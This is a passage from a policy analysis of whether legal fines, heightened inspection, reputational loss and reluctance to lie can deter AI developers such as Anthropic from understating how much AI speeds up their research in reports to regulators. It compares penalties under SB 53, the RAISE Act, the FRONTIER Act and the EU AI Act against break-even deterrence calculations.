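A company might expect that winning would protect it from the fine. It could become so rich that a $20 billion fine hardly mattered, or so important to the government that officials would not want to punish it. IFP warns that automated research could concentrate economic power in one company, though it calls this risk speculative. AI might also advance faster than the courts could act. Cotra argues that if the current acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. A company that believed this would have little reason to worry about a penalty three years away.

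Write *q* for the chance that the company ends up out of reach before the penalty arrives. The break-even fine becomes

G ÷ [p × (1 − q)]

With a *p* of 5%, the fine has to be 40 times the gain if *q* is 50% and 200 times the gain if *q* is 90%. The required fine grows without limit as *q* approaches 1. No public evidence shows that any AI company reasons this way, but a company that did would be unlikely to write it down.

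### Doubts about the largest gains

The race argument depends on the leader staying ahead long enough to profit, and Anthropic's recent results give some reason to doubt that it would. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, links the company's slower third-quarter growth partly to a period when its models compared less well with competitors'. Price cuts and discounts also reduced its revenue by about $600 million from one quarter to the next. Investors have valued several AI developers at hundreds of billions of dollars or more each, which would be odd if they were sure that one company would take almost everything. But they may expect a single winner and not know which one it will be.

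Rivals can also copy a leader, for example by distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. IFP wants US agencies to help companies prevent this. Distillation is much harder if the company uses its best model only internally, because competitors can't send that model questions. A company with a high speedup could therefore protect its lead by delaying releases, although it would give up sales.

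A shortage of chips or data could also limit the value of a lead. Todd estimated in spring 2026 that making researchers 1.6 times as productive would speed up AI progress only about 1.2 times. IFP thinks that even fully automated research might only keep progress at its current rate. This objection is weaker for Anthropic than it was in the spring, because Chan and Huamani reported that METR found no such bottleneck holding back the company's progress in the autumn.

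These objections lower the real value of a lead, but a company decides what to report based on what it believes a lead is worth. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's S-1 to mean that the company's core business plan is "closing the loop", or using AI to improve AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals if this fails. A company with that view would value a few months of uninterrupted research very highly.

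Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, and its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that it must balance shareholders' financial interests against the responsible development of AI and the interests of the people it affects. Amodei wrote in November that the company had often given up revenue or a substantial part of its lead for its mission. If so, the profit calculations above overstate how tempted Anthropic would be to understate its speedup, but a regulator couldn't assume the same of every developer.

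### The temptation to look fast

A company that wants to sell shares may prefer to report a high speedup, because investors pay for growth. Anthropic first filed its S-1 publicly on 26 October 2026. An amendment a week later added that, judging by internal estimates and expectations for future models, the company "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI". Anthropic put this among the risk factors, which warn investors what could go wrong. Disclosure there helps protect a company against later complaints that it hid a risk, but it could also attract buyers who hope faster research will lead to faster growth.

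Anthropic had combined warnings with impressive figures before. Fortune (2026) reported that in June, when Anthropic was already preparing to go public, it announced that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code added to its codebase, while also urging an industrywide pause. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) says critics have long called this "doom marketing". They mean that Anthropic advertises its products by describing them as dangerously good.

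The same dispute followed Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). Amodei wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its next generation, and that companies had to slow down so that safety work could keep up. Anthropic immediately committed to one of the plan's three steps, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The other two, limits agreed among companies in democratic countries and coordination with authoritarian governments, depended on other people.

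Karpf (2026) pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was calling for a slowdown while winning the race, preparing to sell shares and boasting of a potential market worth $30 trillion. Either sincere concern or clever marketing could have produced the essay. The outside access is better evidence of sincerity because it exposed Anthropic to criticism. METR used that access to conclude that the company's public risk report in August "overall understates" the acceleration.

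Amodei argued that a coordinated slowdown would give developers time for safety work without taking away their commercial advantage. Companies would then have less reason to understate their speedup, since a company that slows down together with its rivals doesn't fall behind them. But cheating would also become more rewarding, because a company that secretly kept going at full speed would gain more ground on rivals that had slowed down than on rivals still racing.

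### One figure or several

A company's incentives to look fast and to look slow can cancel out if it must report the same figure to everyone. A 0.07% rise in the share price of a $1.5 trillion company is worth $1 billion to shareholders. If investors like a high speedup even slightly, the company has as much to gain from reporting one as from avoiding a delay of a few weeks. The share price would have to rise by 6.7% to offset a $100 billion gain from understating the speedup.

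Investors might instead see a high figure as a sign that restrictions are coming. Anthropic's listing is slight evidence against this. The company sold its shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, two weeks after both the warning in the S-1 and METR's finding that progress had roughly doubled. But many other things affect a share price, and no law would have restricted Anthropic for crossing the threshold.

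Confidential reports, like those in the FRONTIER Act, would let a company tell regulators and investors different things. It could report a speedup of 1.9 to the government while telling investors that its engineers produce eight times as much code. It might not have to lie, because speedup and code output are different measures.

Anthropic's public descriptions of AI research speedup in 2026 included "not yet by a factor of 2" in the August risk report, "drastically faster" in the September essay and "may imminently meet" in the November filing. All three could be accurate, since they differ in date and in what they measure (the essay described the whole industry). Nobody has shown that Anthropic chose the wording to suit each audience, but a regulator could still learn something by comparing such statements.

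Companies will probably still be tempted to look fast after the listing. Ortutay reports that Anthropic's spending plans would use up its cash quickly if it couldn't raise more soon, and that OpenAI plans to go public no earlier than next year. Google can pay for AI research out of its advertising profits, so it has less need to impress investors with its speedup. A threshold would therefore give it a stronger reason, on balance, to report a low one.

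## Could any lawful fine be large enough?

At the working detection probability of 5%, deterring a company that expects to gain $50 million, the smallest of the three gains considered above, takes a $1 billion fine. California's and New York's frontier AI laws cap the penalty for a false statement at $1 million to $3 million. A bill in Congress and the EU's AI Act provide for much larger penalties, though neither was written specifically to address research speedup.

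### What the statutes allow

The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15* sets the penalty for breaking SB 53. A developer with annual revenue above $500 million owes up to $1 million per violation, depending on the severity, and only the state's Attorney General may sue. SB 53 bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how the company manages it, unless the company made the statement in good faith and it was reasonable in the circumstances.

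From January 2027, the New York State Senate's *Section 1427 Violations* (2026) will allow fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. The state's Attorney General enforces this law too, and private parties cannot sue under it. The false-statement ban in the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* closely follows California's and has the same good-faith exception.

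California and New York don't limit their bans on false statements to published documents, so both bans seem to cover the confidential summaries that companies must send about the risks of internal use. But the state's Attorney General would have to persuade a court that a speedup figure was a statement about catastrophic risk. If a company sent four false quarterly summaries in a year, and the court counted each one as a violation, the company would owe at most $4 million in California and $10 million in New York.

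The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as introduced in July, would also cap fines at $1 million per violation, but it would count each day that a violation continued as a separate violation. The US Attorney General could sue, as could any state attorney general who had opted in to receive the developers' reports, which would make enforcement less dependent on one office.

The bill's false-statement clause is narrower than the states' bans. It forbids a developer to "knowingly make an inaccurate statement", or knowingly give a false impression, in the report it publishes when it releases a model, and it has a good-faith exception. The clause does not cover the confidential summaries on internal use, which come under a different subsection. A company could therefore put a false speedup figure in a summary without breaking the clause. If it never released its best research model,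 it would not have to publish a report on that model.

Prosecutors could also argue that a company that sends a false summary has not met its duty to summarise its assessment. The bill also penalises the largest developers for material misrepresentations or omissions in the reports they file after an independent verifier's assessment, again at up to $1 million a day. That provision does not require proof of knowledge, and the assessments cover internal use. But those reports mainly summarise the verifier's findings, so they might not contain the company's own estimate of *s*.

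A general federal criminal law also forbids knowingly and wilfully making materially false statements to the government, which would include false statements in the summaries sent to the Department of Commerce. A court can fine a convicted company up to $500,000, or twice its gain or twice other people's loss if either is larger. A fine of twice the gain deters a risk-neutral company only if *p* is at least 50%. Prosecutors would also have to prove the size of the gain to a jury beyond reasonable doubt.

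The EU's AI Act has the highest maximum. The European Commission can fine a provider of general-purpose models up to 3% of its worldwide turnover in the preceding financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can do so only if the provider broke the rules intentionally or negligently, for example by giving incorrect or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information. The Commission imposes the fine itself, and the provider can then challenge it before the EU's Court of Justice.

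For Anthropic, that maximum depends on the year. Its reported growth rates imply revenue of about $33 billion in the first three quarters of 2026. If the fourth quarter only matches the third, the year's total will be about $50 billion, and the Commission could fine Anthropic up to $1.5 billion in 2027. A fine in 2026 would have been based on 2025 revenue. Four quarters like the third quarter of 2025 would total $5.5 billion, making the maximum $166 million. Alphabet, Google's parent company, had revenue of about $400 billion in 2025, so its maximum would be about $12 billion if the Commission counted the whole group.

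| Law | Who enforces it | Maximum for a year of false reports |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | California's Attorney General | $4 million |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | New York's Attorney General | $10 million |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | US Attorney General and opted-in state attorneys general | $365 million |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | 3% of turnover (about $1.5 billion for Anthropic, $12 billion for Alphabet) |

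The figures for the two states are based on four false summaries, and the figure for the FRONTIER Act is based on one violation that lasts all year. All four figures apply only if the law covers the false speedup number.

### The fines that deterrence requires

The next table gives the break-even fine for the three gains at four values of *p*. The highest value of *p*, 50%, is well above the 1% to 20% that the evidence supports.

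| Gain | p = 1% | p = 4% | p = 10% | p = 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $50 million | $5 billion | $1.25 billion | $500 million | $100 million |
| $1 billion | $100 billion | $25 billion | $10 billion | $2 billion |
| $100 billion | $10 trillion | $2.5 trillion | $1 trillion | $200 billion |

The state maxima are below every figure in the table. A year of daily penalties under the FRONTIER Act exceeds only the $100 million at the top right. The EU maximum for Anthropic is large enough for a gain of $50 million if *p* is at least 4%, but too small for a gain of $1 billion even if *p* is 50%.

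In the running example, a company with a true speedup of 2.1 reports 1.9 and gains $500 million, and lying raises its chance of a fine by 3.8 percentage points. If it faced a year of penalties at $1 million a day, the expected cost would be

0.038 × $365 million ≈ $14 million

The company would gain about 36 times as much as it expected to lose. At $1 million a day, the violation would have to continue for 36 years before the total fine reached the break-even $13 billion.

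The maximum fine may be lower than $365 million, because the company could argue that its violation ended on the day it filed the report. If a court agreed, the maximum would be $1 million. If the company instead filed a new false report every quarter and each counted as a separate continuing violation, the maximum after a year would be about $914 million. The expected cost would then be $35 million, still far below the gain.

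A legislature could simply write a larger number into the law. Several things limit how far that would help.

### What a company can pay

Steven Shavell showed in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986) that people who could not pay for all the harm they might cause have too little reason to be careful. Someone with $1 million who might cause $10 million of damage will act as if the damage were $1 million, since they can't lose more than that. Fines work in the same way. If a company has assets worth *A*, a fine above *A* deters no better than a fine of *A*, so the largest gain that any fine can deter is

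p × A

Anthropic was worth $1.5 trillion when it listed. If *p* is 5%, a fine equal to that entire value would deter gains of up to $75 billion. The company's value would therefore cover a fine large enough to deter a gain of $50 million or $1 billion, but not one large enough to deter a gain of $100 billion.

The most a government could collect is much less than $1.5 trillion. Investors value Anthropic mainly for its future profits, and those depend on staff who could leave and on computing contracts that a ruined company could not pay for. Anthropic already needs to raise more cash for its spending plans, and a very large unpaid fine would make that difficult.

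Smaller developers reach this limit much sooner. The FRONTIER Act's middle tier starts at $50 million in revenue over three years, so one year of daily penalties could cost a company just above that line seven times its revenue for those three years. The company would also have spent at least $1 billion on AI, but much of that money would no longer be available to pay the fine.

A company's assets also depend on how the race between developers turns out. Suppose, for illustration, that a company has a 50% chance of going bankrupt before a court could fine it, whether or not it lies. It would pay the fine only if it survived, so the break-even fine doubles. A company can escape punishment by failing or by becoming too powerful to punish, and a developer that expects one or the other has little reason to fear a fine.

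### Proportion to the offence

The US Constitution forbids excessive fines, and the leading case concerns a failure to report. Hosep Bajakajian tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without declaring it. The money was lawful, but the government wanted to keep all of it. In 1998 the Supreme Court ruled that taking the full amount would be grossly disproportional to the offence, because the only harm was that the government would not have known the cash had left the country.

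A company that had understated its speedup by 0.2 could make the same argument against a fine of $13 billion. The government would reply that the information mattered for public safety and that the company had $500 million to gain, whereas Bajakajian had no crime to hide. Courts also give some weight to a legislature's view of how serious an offence is. The company might not be able to use this argument, because in 1989 the Court left open whether the ban on excessive fines protects corporations.

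The Court has been stricter about punitive damages, the extra sums that a defendant pays a victim as punishment. It wrote in 2003 that few awards of ten or more times the compensation for the harm would be constitutional. Fines set by statute do not have to follow that guideline, but it suggests what judges might consider fair. If a court would accept a fine of at most nine times the gain, the fine could deter only if *p* were at least 11%.

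Judges sometimes accept the economic argument for a higher multiple. Later in 2003, a federal appeals court upheld punitive damages of $186,000 each, 37 times their compensation, for two guests whom a motel had knowingly put in a room with bedbugs. Judge Richard Posner reasoned partly that a business that often escapes detection should pay more when it gets caught. The total was small, though, and a court might hesitate to apply the same multiple to a gain of $500 million.

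European law has a similar limit. The AI Act requires fines to be proportionate as well as dissuasive, and the Commission must consider the nature, gravity and duration of the violation. A low chance of detection makes a fine less dissuasive without making the violation more serious. The Commission would therefore find it easier to justify the full 3% for a company that hid a speedup of 3 for two years than for one that reported a speedup of 1.9 instead of 2.1 for one quarter.

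### Reluctance to impose large fines

Legislators have repeatedly chosen smaller fines for AI companies. To address opponents' concerns, California legislators cut the bill's maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and added the good-faith exception, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025). New York first passed maximums of $10 million and $30 million and then cut them to $1 million and $3 million, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

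An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have set penalties that grew with the size of the project. It would have allowed fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train a model, and 30% for later violations, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California’s SB 53 and New York’s RAISE Act*. For a hypothetical $1 billion training run, the maximum fine would have been $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for later ones. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

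The politics may now be changing. Democrats won majorities in both chambers of Congress in November (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) count three serious federal bills on frontier AI, including a revised FRONTIER Act. Unlike the July version of that act, none would override stronger state laws, so a state could keep or raise its own fines.

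Courts are also less willing to convict when the punishment is very high, as Becker noted, and prosecutors may hold back too. Even a mild version of this effect makes large fines much less effective. In the running example, the expected penalty has to rise 36-fold, from $14 million to $500 million. If *p* stays the same, a fine 36 times as large is enough. But suppose that each doubling of the fine lowers *p* by about 30% (an invented figure). The expected penalty then grows only with the square root of the fine, so the fine has to be about 1,300 times as large (36 squared), or more than $470 billion. If each doubling cut *p* in half, the expected penalty would not rise at all, and no fine would be large enough.

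Governments can sometimes obtain very large sums. *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta agreed that month to pay up to $17.1 billion to settle claims by 52 attorneys general that its platforms harmed children. That is more than the $13 billion needed in the running example. But Meta was facing a jury over alleged injuries to children, in litigation that involved thousands of cases. The company denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. An attorney general whose case rested on one disputed speedup figure would have much less bargaining power.

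### The cost to honest companies

Large fines also raise the cost of mistakes. In the running example, an honest company has a 2.5% chance of a wrongful fine. If the government sets the fine at the break-even level, the honest company's expected loss is

0.025 × (G ÷ 0.038) ≈ 0.66 × G

An honest company's expected fines for each report are therefore about two thirds of what a liar would gain, however large that gain is. If lying is worth $1 billion, the expected fines are about $660 million. If lying is worth $100 billion, they are about $66 billion, and few companies would stay in a business with that kind of risk.

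Good-faith exceptions like those in the state laws protect honest companies, if courts can recognise good faith, but they also make guilty companies harder to punish.

A court may also be unable to undo a mistaken punishment. A jury convicted Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice in 2002, after its staff had destroyed documents about Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005 because the trial judge had given the jury faulty instructions, but by then the firm had lost its clients and almost all of its staff. An AI company could likewise lose researchers and customers while it appeals, and refunding its fine wouldn't bring them back.

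### No reason to stop at a small lie

George Stigler argued in *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws* (1970) that maximum punishments for minor offences remove marginal deterrence, the incentive for lawbreakers to do less harm. A thief who will lose a hand for stealing $5 may as well steal $5,000.

A company just above a reporting threshold gains nothing from a larger lie, since reporting a speedup of 1.9 avoids the same duties as reporting 1.2. But it could protect a small lie by committing a worse offence, such as deleting the logs that would expose it. In an invented example, a company with $20 billion in assets has already filed a false report, and deleting its logs would lower its chance of punishment from 10% to 4%. The fine for both lying and destroying evidence is $20 billion, which is everything the company has.

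| Fine for the lie alone | Expected penalty if it keeps the logs | Expected penalty if it deletes them |
|---|---|---|
| $20 billion | $2 billion | $0.8 billion |
| $5 billion | $0.5 billion | $0.8 billion |

If the fine for the lie alone takes everything the company has, deleting the logs saves it $1.2 billion in expected penalties. If that fine is $5 billion, the company does better to keep the logs. The lower fine preserves the evidence, but it also cuts the expected penalty for lying from at least $0.8 billion to $0.5 billion, so more companies would lie. A government whose maximum fine is limited by what companies can pay has to choose between preserving evidence and deterring lies.

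Daily penalties give a company some reason to correct a false report. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company that corrected its figure after 30 days would owe at most $30 million, compared with $365 million after a year. This incentive works only if the company expects someone to find the lie, because a correction draws attention to it.

### Fines that arrive late

A company can invest the money from a lie until it has to pay the fine. If it requires a return of 12% a year, the rate assumed earlier for Anthropic's investors, a fine due in four years deters only as well as one 64% as large that it had to pay today. To make up for a delay of *T* years at a return of *r*, the break-even fine has to be

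(G ÷ p) × (1 + r)^T

Four years is a realistic delay for a large case. The litigation behind Meta's settlement began in 2022, and the company settled before the trial ended. Some cases take much longer. The European Commission fined the chipmaker Intel €1.06 billion in 2009 for conduct that began in 2002, and the EU's highest court upheld the fine's annulment in 2024.

The race between AI developers could be over long before then. Suppose the company considering the lie expects to win, and each year there is a 20% chance (an invented figure) that the winner pulls so far ahead that no government could punish it. The chance that a government could still punish the company after four years is 0.8⁴, or 41%. The next table applies both effects to the running example, with its gain of $500 million and *p* of 3.8%.

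| Years until the company pays | Break-even fine with a 12% return | Break-even fine if the race may also end |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $13 billion | $13 billion |
| 1 | $15 billion | $18 billion |
| 4 | $21 billion | $51 billion |
| 8 | $33 billion | $194 billion |

A legislature could cancel the ordinary effect of delay by charging interest on the fine from the date of the false report. Interest would not help if the company became too powerful to punish. A fine based on turnover also partly adjusts for delay, because a company that grows quickly after lying faces a higher maximum fine by the time the Commission decides.

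Federal agencies also have only five years to sue for a civil penalty, unless Congress sets another period. The Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that in a fraud case this period starts when the fraud occurs, even if the government discovers it later. Evidence that emerged six years after a false speedup report would therefore come too late for a civil fine.

### Where a fine is enough

Dividing the gain by the largest available fine gives the lowest detection probability at which that fine deters a risk-neutral company. The last row of the next table uses the maximum value of Meta's settlement as a rough guide to the most a US government might obtain. "Never" means the gain is larger than the fine, so the company would profit even if the government always caught it.

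| Largest fine | Gain of $50 million | Gain of $1 billion | Gain of $100 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53, $4 million | Never | Never | Never |
| RAISE Act, $10 million | Never | Never | Never |
| FRONTIER Act, $365 million | 14% | Never | Never |
| EU AI Act, $1.5 billion (Anthropic) | 3.3% | 67% | Never |
| EU AI Act, $12 billion (Alphabet) | 0.4% | 8.3% | Never |
| Sum as large as Meta's settlement, $17.1 billion | 0.3% | 5.8% | Never |

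The EU maximum fine would deter Anthropic from a false report that gains it $50 million, at the working *p* of 5%. But a four-year delay in the fine, with a 12% annual return, would raise the necessary *p* from 3.3% to 5.2%, just above the working value. The FRONTIER Act's penalties would deter only large lies that the regulator has a good chance of catching.

With a gain of $1 billion, the EU maximum could deter a company as large as Alphabet if *p* were above 8.3%. A *p* that high is plausible for a large lie but not for a small one. Deterring Anthropic at a *p* of 5% would take a fine of $20 billion, or about 40% of its likely 2026 revenue. Anthropic could perhaps pay that by selling shares, but a legislature would have to set a maximum more than 13 times as high as the EU's, and a court would have to find the fine proportionate.

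If the gain were $100 billion, the fine would have to be $500 billion even at a *p* of 20%, the top of the plausible range. That is a third of Anthropic's value at listing and about 29 times the most that Meta agreed to pay.

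## Why do many firms report honestly when expected fines are small?

The expected-penalty calculation implies that a company with $1 billion to gain could safely ignore almost every fine in current law. But Winston Harrington pointed out in 1988 that US regulators rarely inspected most polluters and seldom fined the violators they found, yet factories were "thought to be in compliance a large part of the time". Economists call this the Harrington paradox, because the same calculation predicts that factories would break pollution rules more often.

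If firms often obey rules they could profitably break, something other than the fine is deterring them, and it might also deter AI companies from misreporting how much AI speeds up their research.

### The threat of closer inspection

Harrington argued that firms comply even when fines are small because they expect more inspections if they are caught. In the model, the regulator sorts firms into an ordinary group and a watched group, which it inspects more often and fines more heavily. An ordinary firm moves to the watched group if an inspector catches it breaking the rules. It can return only after an inspector finds it complying.

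In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) tested the model on 114 students, who played firms. The fines are in experimental dollars.

| | Ordinary group | Watched group |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of inspection | 20% | 50% |
| Fine for a violation | 50 | 300 |
| Expected fine per round | 10 | 150 |

Inspections always revealed the truth, and after each round there was a 90% chance of another round. In one version, complying cost 200 a round, and a firm that passed an inspection in the watched group had a 90% chance of returning to the ordinary group. A watched firm that thought only about the current round would break the rules, because complying cost more than the expected fine of 150.

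A firm that thinks further ahead would comply. If it kept breaking the rules, each round in the watched group would cost it 140 more in expected fines than a round in the ordinary group. After allowing for the chance that the game ends or that an inspector sends the firm back, a place in the ordinary group is worth 500. Complying gives the firm a 45% chance of getting that place (a 50% chance of inspection times 90%), and there is a 90% chance that another round follows. The prospect of leaving is therefore worth 202.50. Adding the expected fine of 150, the firm would pay up to 352.50 to comply:

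highest cost worth paying = p₂F₂ + β × p₂ × u × (p₂F₂ − p₁F₁) ÷ [1 − β × (1 − p₁)]

Here *p* is the chance of inspection and *F* is the fine, with 1 marking the ordinary group and 2 the watched group. The chance of returning to the ordinary group after a clean inspection is *u*, and β is the weight the firm gives the next round (0.9 in the experiment).

With a cost of 200, the model predicts that no ordinary firm complies and every watched firm does. The students complied 11% of the time in the ordinary group and 63% in the watched group, so the threat of future inspections influenced them, but less sharply than in the model. This threat also seems to matter outside the laboratory. *Escalation of Scrutiny* (Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer, 2020) estimated how US plants respond when regulators designate them high-priority violators. In their model, ending this escalation without changing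 total fines would raise pollution damage by 164%.

A watched group would help much less if the government wanted every speedup report to be true. The firm in the example breaks the rules until an inspector catches it, complies until it leaves the watched group, and then starts again, so in the long run it complies about 31% of the time. *Targeting Enforcement to Improve Compliance with Environmental Regulations* (Friesen, 2001) shows that two groups have no advantage over one if the regulator wants full compliance. A firm that always complies pays the same cost in either group, so the threat of being moved doesn't affect it. Firms in the ordinary group will always comply only if the expected fine there exceeds their gain from cheating, as in the simple formula.

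Closer scrutiny can also be a burden in itself, which the model leaves out. If it cost an AI company $50 million a year for three years (invented numbers), it would add $150 million to the sanction but, at a *p* of 5%, only $7.5 million to the expected penalty.

Even in the watched group, the threat is too weak to deter lies that bring large gains. Suppose that Anthropic reports once a year, faces the EU's maximum fine of about $1.5 billion, and requires a 12% return. Suppose also that the chance of a perfect inspection is 5% in the ordinary group and 20% in the watched group (both figures are invented), and that Anthropic always leaves the watched group after a clean inspection. By the formula, the regulator could then deter lies worth up to about $565 million in the watched group, compared with $300 million from the fine alone. In the ordinary group, Anthropic would lie for any gain above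 $75 million.

The threat also depends on how likely future rounds are. If the chance of another round in the experiment fell from 90% to 50%, the highest cost worth paying would fall from 352.50 to 202.50. In a last round, it would be 150, the expected fine. The threat would likewise be weaker for a company that expects the race between AI developers to end soon.

Measurement error weakens the threat further. With access like METR's, a check might flag 11% of small lies and 5% of honest reports, so honesty would hardly help a watched company escape. Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, adds that Harrington's results depend heavily on the assumptions that firms are identical and that the regulator knows their compliance costs. No regulator knows what an AI company would gain from a lie, and plausible figures run from $50 million to $100 billion.

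### How often firms really comply

*A dissolving paradox* (Nyborg and Telle, 2004) doubts that there was much of a paradox. Harrington's evidence came from US studies of the late 1970s and early 1980s, and several later papers relied on Harrington or on the same studies. Nyborg and Telle say that one of those studies contains evidence of widespread violations. They also note that obeying the rules is puzzling only if it costs a firm more than the expected penalty, and reliable figures for that cost are scarce.

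Their data, from Norway between 1992 and 2002, at first seem to confirm the paradox. Firms that had to file yearly self-reports were inspected about once every 27 months. The pollution authority considered prosecution after only about 3% of inspections, yet serious violations rarely persisted.

Inspectors of Norwegian firms found at least one violation in 79% of inspections and a major one in 12%. The firms seem obedient if one counts only serious violations that last, but not if one counts every violation. The authority normally answered a violation with a warning letter and a deadline, and took no further action if the firm put things right. A firm that ignored the warning risked prosecution, with a maximum sentence of 15 years in prison. Firms therefore often committed violations that carried little penalty and mostly avoided those that could be punished severely, as Becker's theory predicts.

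Inspectors visited risky and suspect firms more often and counted a missing internal routine as a violation, so the 79% does not mean that four in five firms polluted illegally. The data also cover only one country, but they are a good reason not to assume that companies obey rules that nobody enforces.

The self-reports are the closest parallel to a speedup report. Officials judged that 57% of them indicated violations, so many firms were giving evidence against themselves. Admitting a minor violation usually led to a warning at most, but deliberate misreporting was a serious crime. In one case from 2000, an aluminium recycling plant accepted a fine of about €250,000, the authorities confiscated a similar amount, and prosecutors charged members of the management with perjury. Nobody knows how many other firms lied without getting caught.

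An AI company that honestly reported a speedup of 2.1 could face a delay to its research, which is much worse than a warning letter. A policy of warning first would also suit a company that wanted to lie only once. It could report 1.9, wait for the warning, correct the figure and keep the months it had gained.

Heyes and Rickman (1999), in *Regulatory dealing*, suggest instead that lenient regulators tolerate violations in some areas in return for better compliance in others. A regulator might similarly overlook a late incident report from an AI company that was candid about its speedup. A company that expects to deal with the same officials for years would value such favours, though probably at less than $1 billion.

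### What investors and customers do

A company that lies may lose far more from the reaction of investors and customers than from the fine. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied all 585 US companies against which federal authorities began enforcement actions for false accounts between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged $23.5 million per company, but the companies lost 38% of their market value on average when news of their misconduct came out.

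Karpoff, Lee and Martin divided that loss into three parts. About a quarter came from the market correcting the share price that the false accounts had inflated, and 9% was expected legal penalties. They attributed the remaining two thirds to lost reputation, meaning that customers, suppliers and lenders would offer the company worse terms. For every dollar of inflated value, a company lost that dollar plus 36 cents in expected legal penalties and $2.71 in reputation.

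The reputation figure is what remains after subtracting the other two parts, so it includes anything else the news revealed, such as incompetent managers. The study also covers only companies the authorities caught, and many of them were small. Still, even a much lower estimate would exceed the fines.

For environmental violations, by contrast, Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly (2005), in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations*, found that companies lost about as much market value as their legal penalties, so damage to reputation could explain little of the loss. The first news of an alleged violation lowered share prices by 1.69% on average, according to a summary of the paper by the asset manager Mirova. Brady, Evans and Wehrly (2019), in *Reputational penalties for environmental violations*, repeated the analysis and again found no significant reputational penalty in the original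 period or in more recent data.

A likely reason for the difference is that false accounts deceive the people who lend to a company, buy its shares or sign long contracts with it, while pollution mostly harms people who live nearby. The people deceived have reason to change how they deal with the company. Consistent with this, Karpoff, Lee and Martin found larger reputational losses at companies that depended more on informal trust.

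A false speedup report to a regulator looks more like pollution. It deceives the government and leaves the public less prepared, but a customer who pays for a coding assistant still gets the same assistant. Investors might welcome the truth, since a company that reported 1.9 when its speedup was 2.4 has been hiding fast progress as well as a risk of restrictions. The comparison is weaker for customers such as banks and government departments, which have to trust an AI company's safety statements because they can't check them all.

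Whether reputation can deter false reports depends on whether investors would react to them as they do to false accounts or as they do to pollution. The companies with false accounts lost an average of a quarter of their value through lost reputation. If Anthropic lost the same share of its $1.5 trillion value, the loss would be about $380 billion. At a 5% chance of exposure, the expected loss would be $19 billion, far more than a gain of $1 billion. If investors reacted as they do to pollution, lost reputation would add almost nothing to the fine.

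If an AI company is listed on the stock market, a false speedup report becomes somewhat more like false accounts. Shareholders can sue over false statements in a prospectus or annual report, and managers who own shares can lose a great deal of money in a day. In the study of false accounts, share prices fell by 25% on average at the first news of trouble. But these consequences mostly depend on the company having misled investors too. If it gave a regulator a false figure in confidence but warned shareholders that its speedup might be above 2, it would have deceived only the regulator. Investors would then have to decide whether managers who lied to the government might also lie to them.

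The risk to a company's reputation can deter false reports even when the gain is fairly large, because the potential loss grows with the company's value. If the chance of exposure is 5%, deterring a $1 billion gain would require Anthropic to expect exposure to reduce its value by $20 billion, or 1.3% of its value at listing. For a $100 billion gain, the loss would have to be $2 trillion, more than the whole company was worth. A developer that expected to dominate the market would also worry less about customers leaving, since they would have nowhere better to go.

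Investors can punish a company for lying only if they know that it lied. Most disputes over whether a speedup was 1.9 or 2.1 would probably resemble the one over Anthropic's August risk report, in which nobody showed that the company had lied.

### Reluctance to lie

Many people tell the truth even when nobody could catch them lying. In a common experiment, a participant rolls a die in private, reports the number and receives a payment equal to it. The researcher can't tell whether any one person lied, but can compare a group's average with the 3.5 expected from honest reports.

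*Preferences for Truth-telling* (Abeler, Nosenzo and Raymond, 2019) combined 429 versions of such experiments from 90 papers, with more than 44,000 participants in 47 countries. On average, participants gave up about three-quarters of what they could have gained by lying. For a die roll, the average report would be 3.5 if everyone were honest and 6 if everyone reported a six, so giving up three-quarters of the gain implies an average of about 4.1. A model based only on expected penalties predicts that everyone reports a six, because *p* is zero.

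Abeler and colleagues conclude that the two main motives for telling the truth are wanting to be honest and wanting to look honest. Both could affect the people who prepare a speedup report. An engineer may refuse to sign a figure they believe is false, and a manager may not want colleagues to think they are a liar.

The experiments do not show that organisations behave the same way. A participant with a die knows the true number, decides alone and keeps the money. In a company, one team collects the data, another chooses the method and a lawyer edits the wording, so each person may feel responsible for only a small part of a misleading report. Managers can also replace someone who objects. But a lie that needs ten people's help can fail if one of them refuses.

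Large gains strain this reluctance to lie more than the tiny payments in the experiments did. A manager who would never lie for $100 might do so to save the company, especially if they believed that a less careful rival would otherwise win. But unlike the threat of future inspections, a dislike of lying doesn't depend on the game being repeated. People in these experiments were honest even though there were no later rounds.

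Ambiguity is probably the greater problem. A die shows one number, but a speedup figure depends on how it is measured, so managers can pick a convenient method and still feel that they have told the truth. Reluctance to lie may therefore stop a company from reporting a speedup of 1.9 when its own staff have settled on 3, but do little to stop it from choosing the more convenient of two defensible methods.

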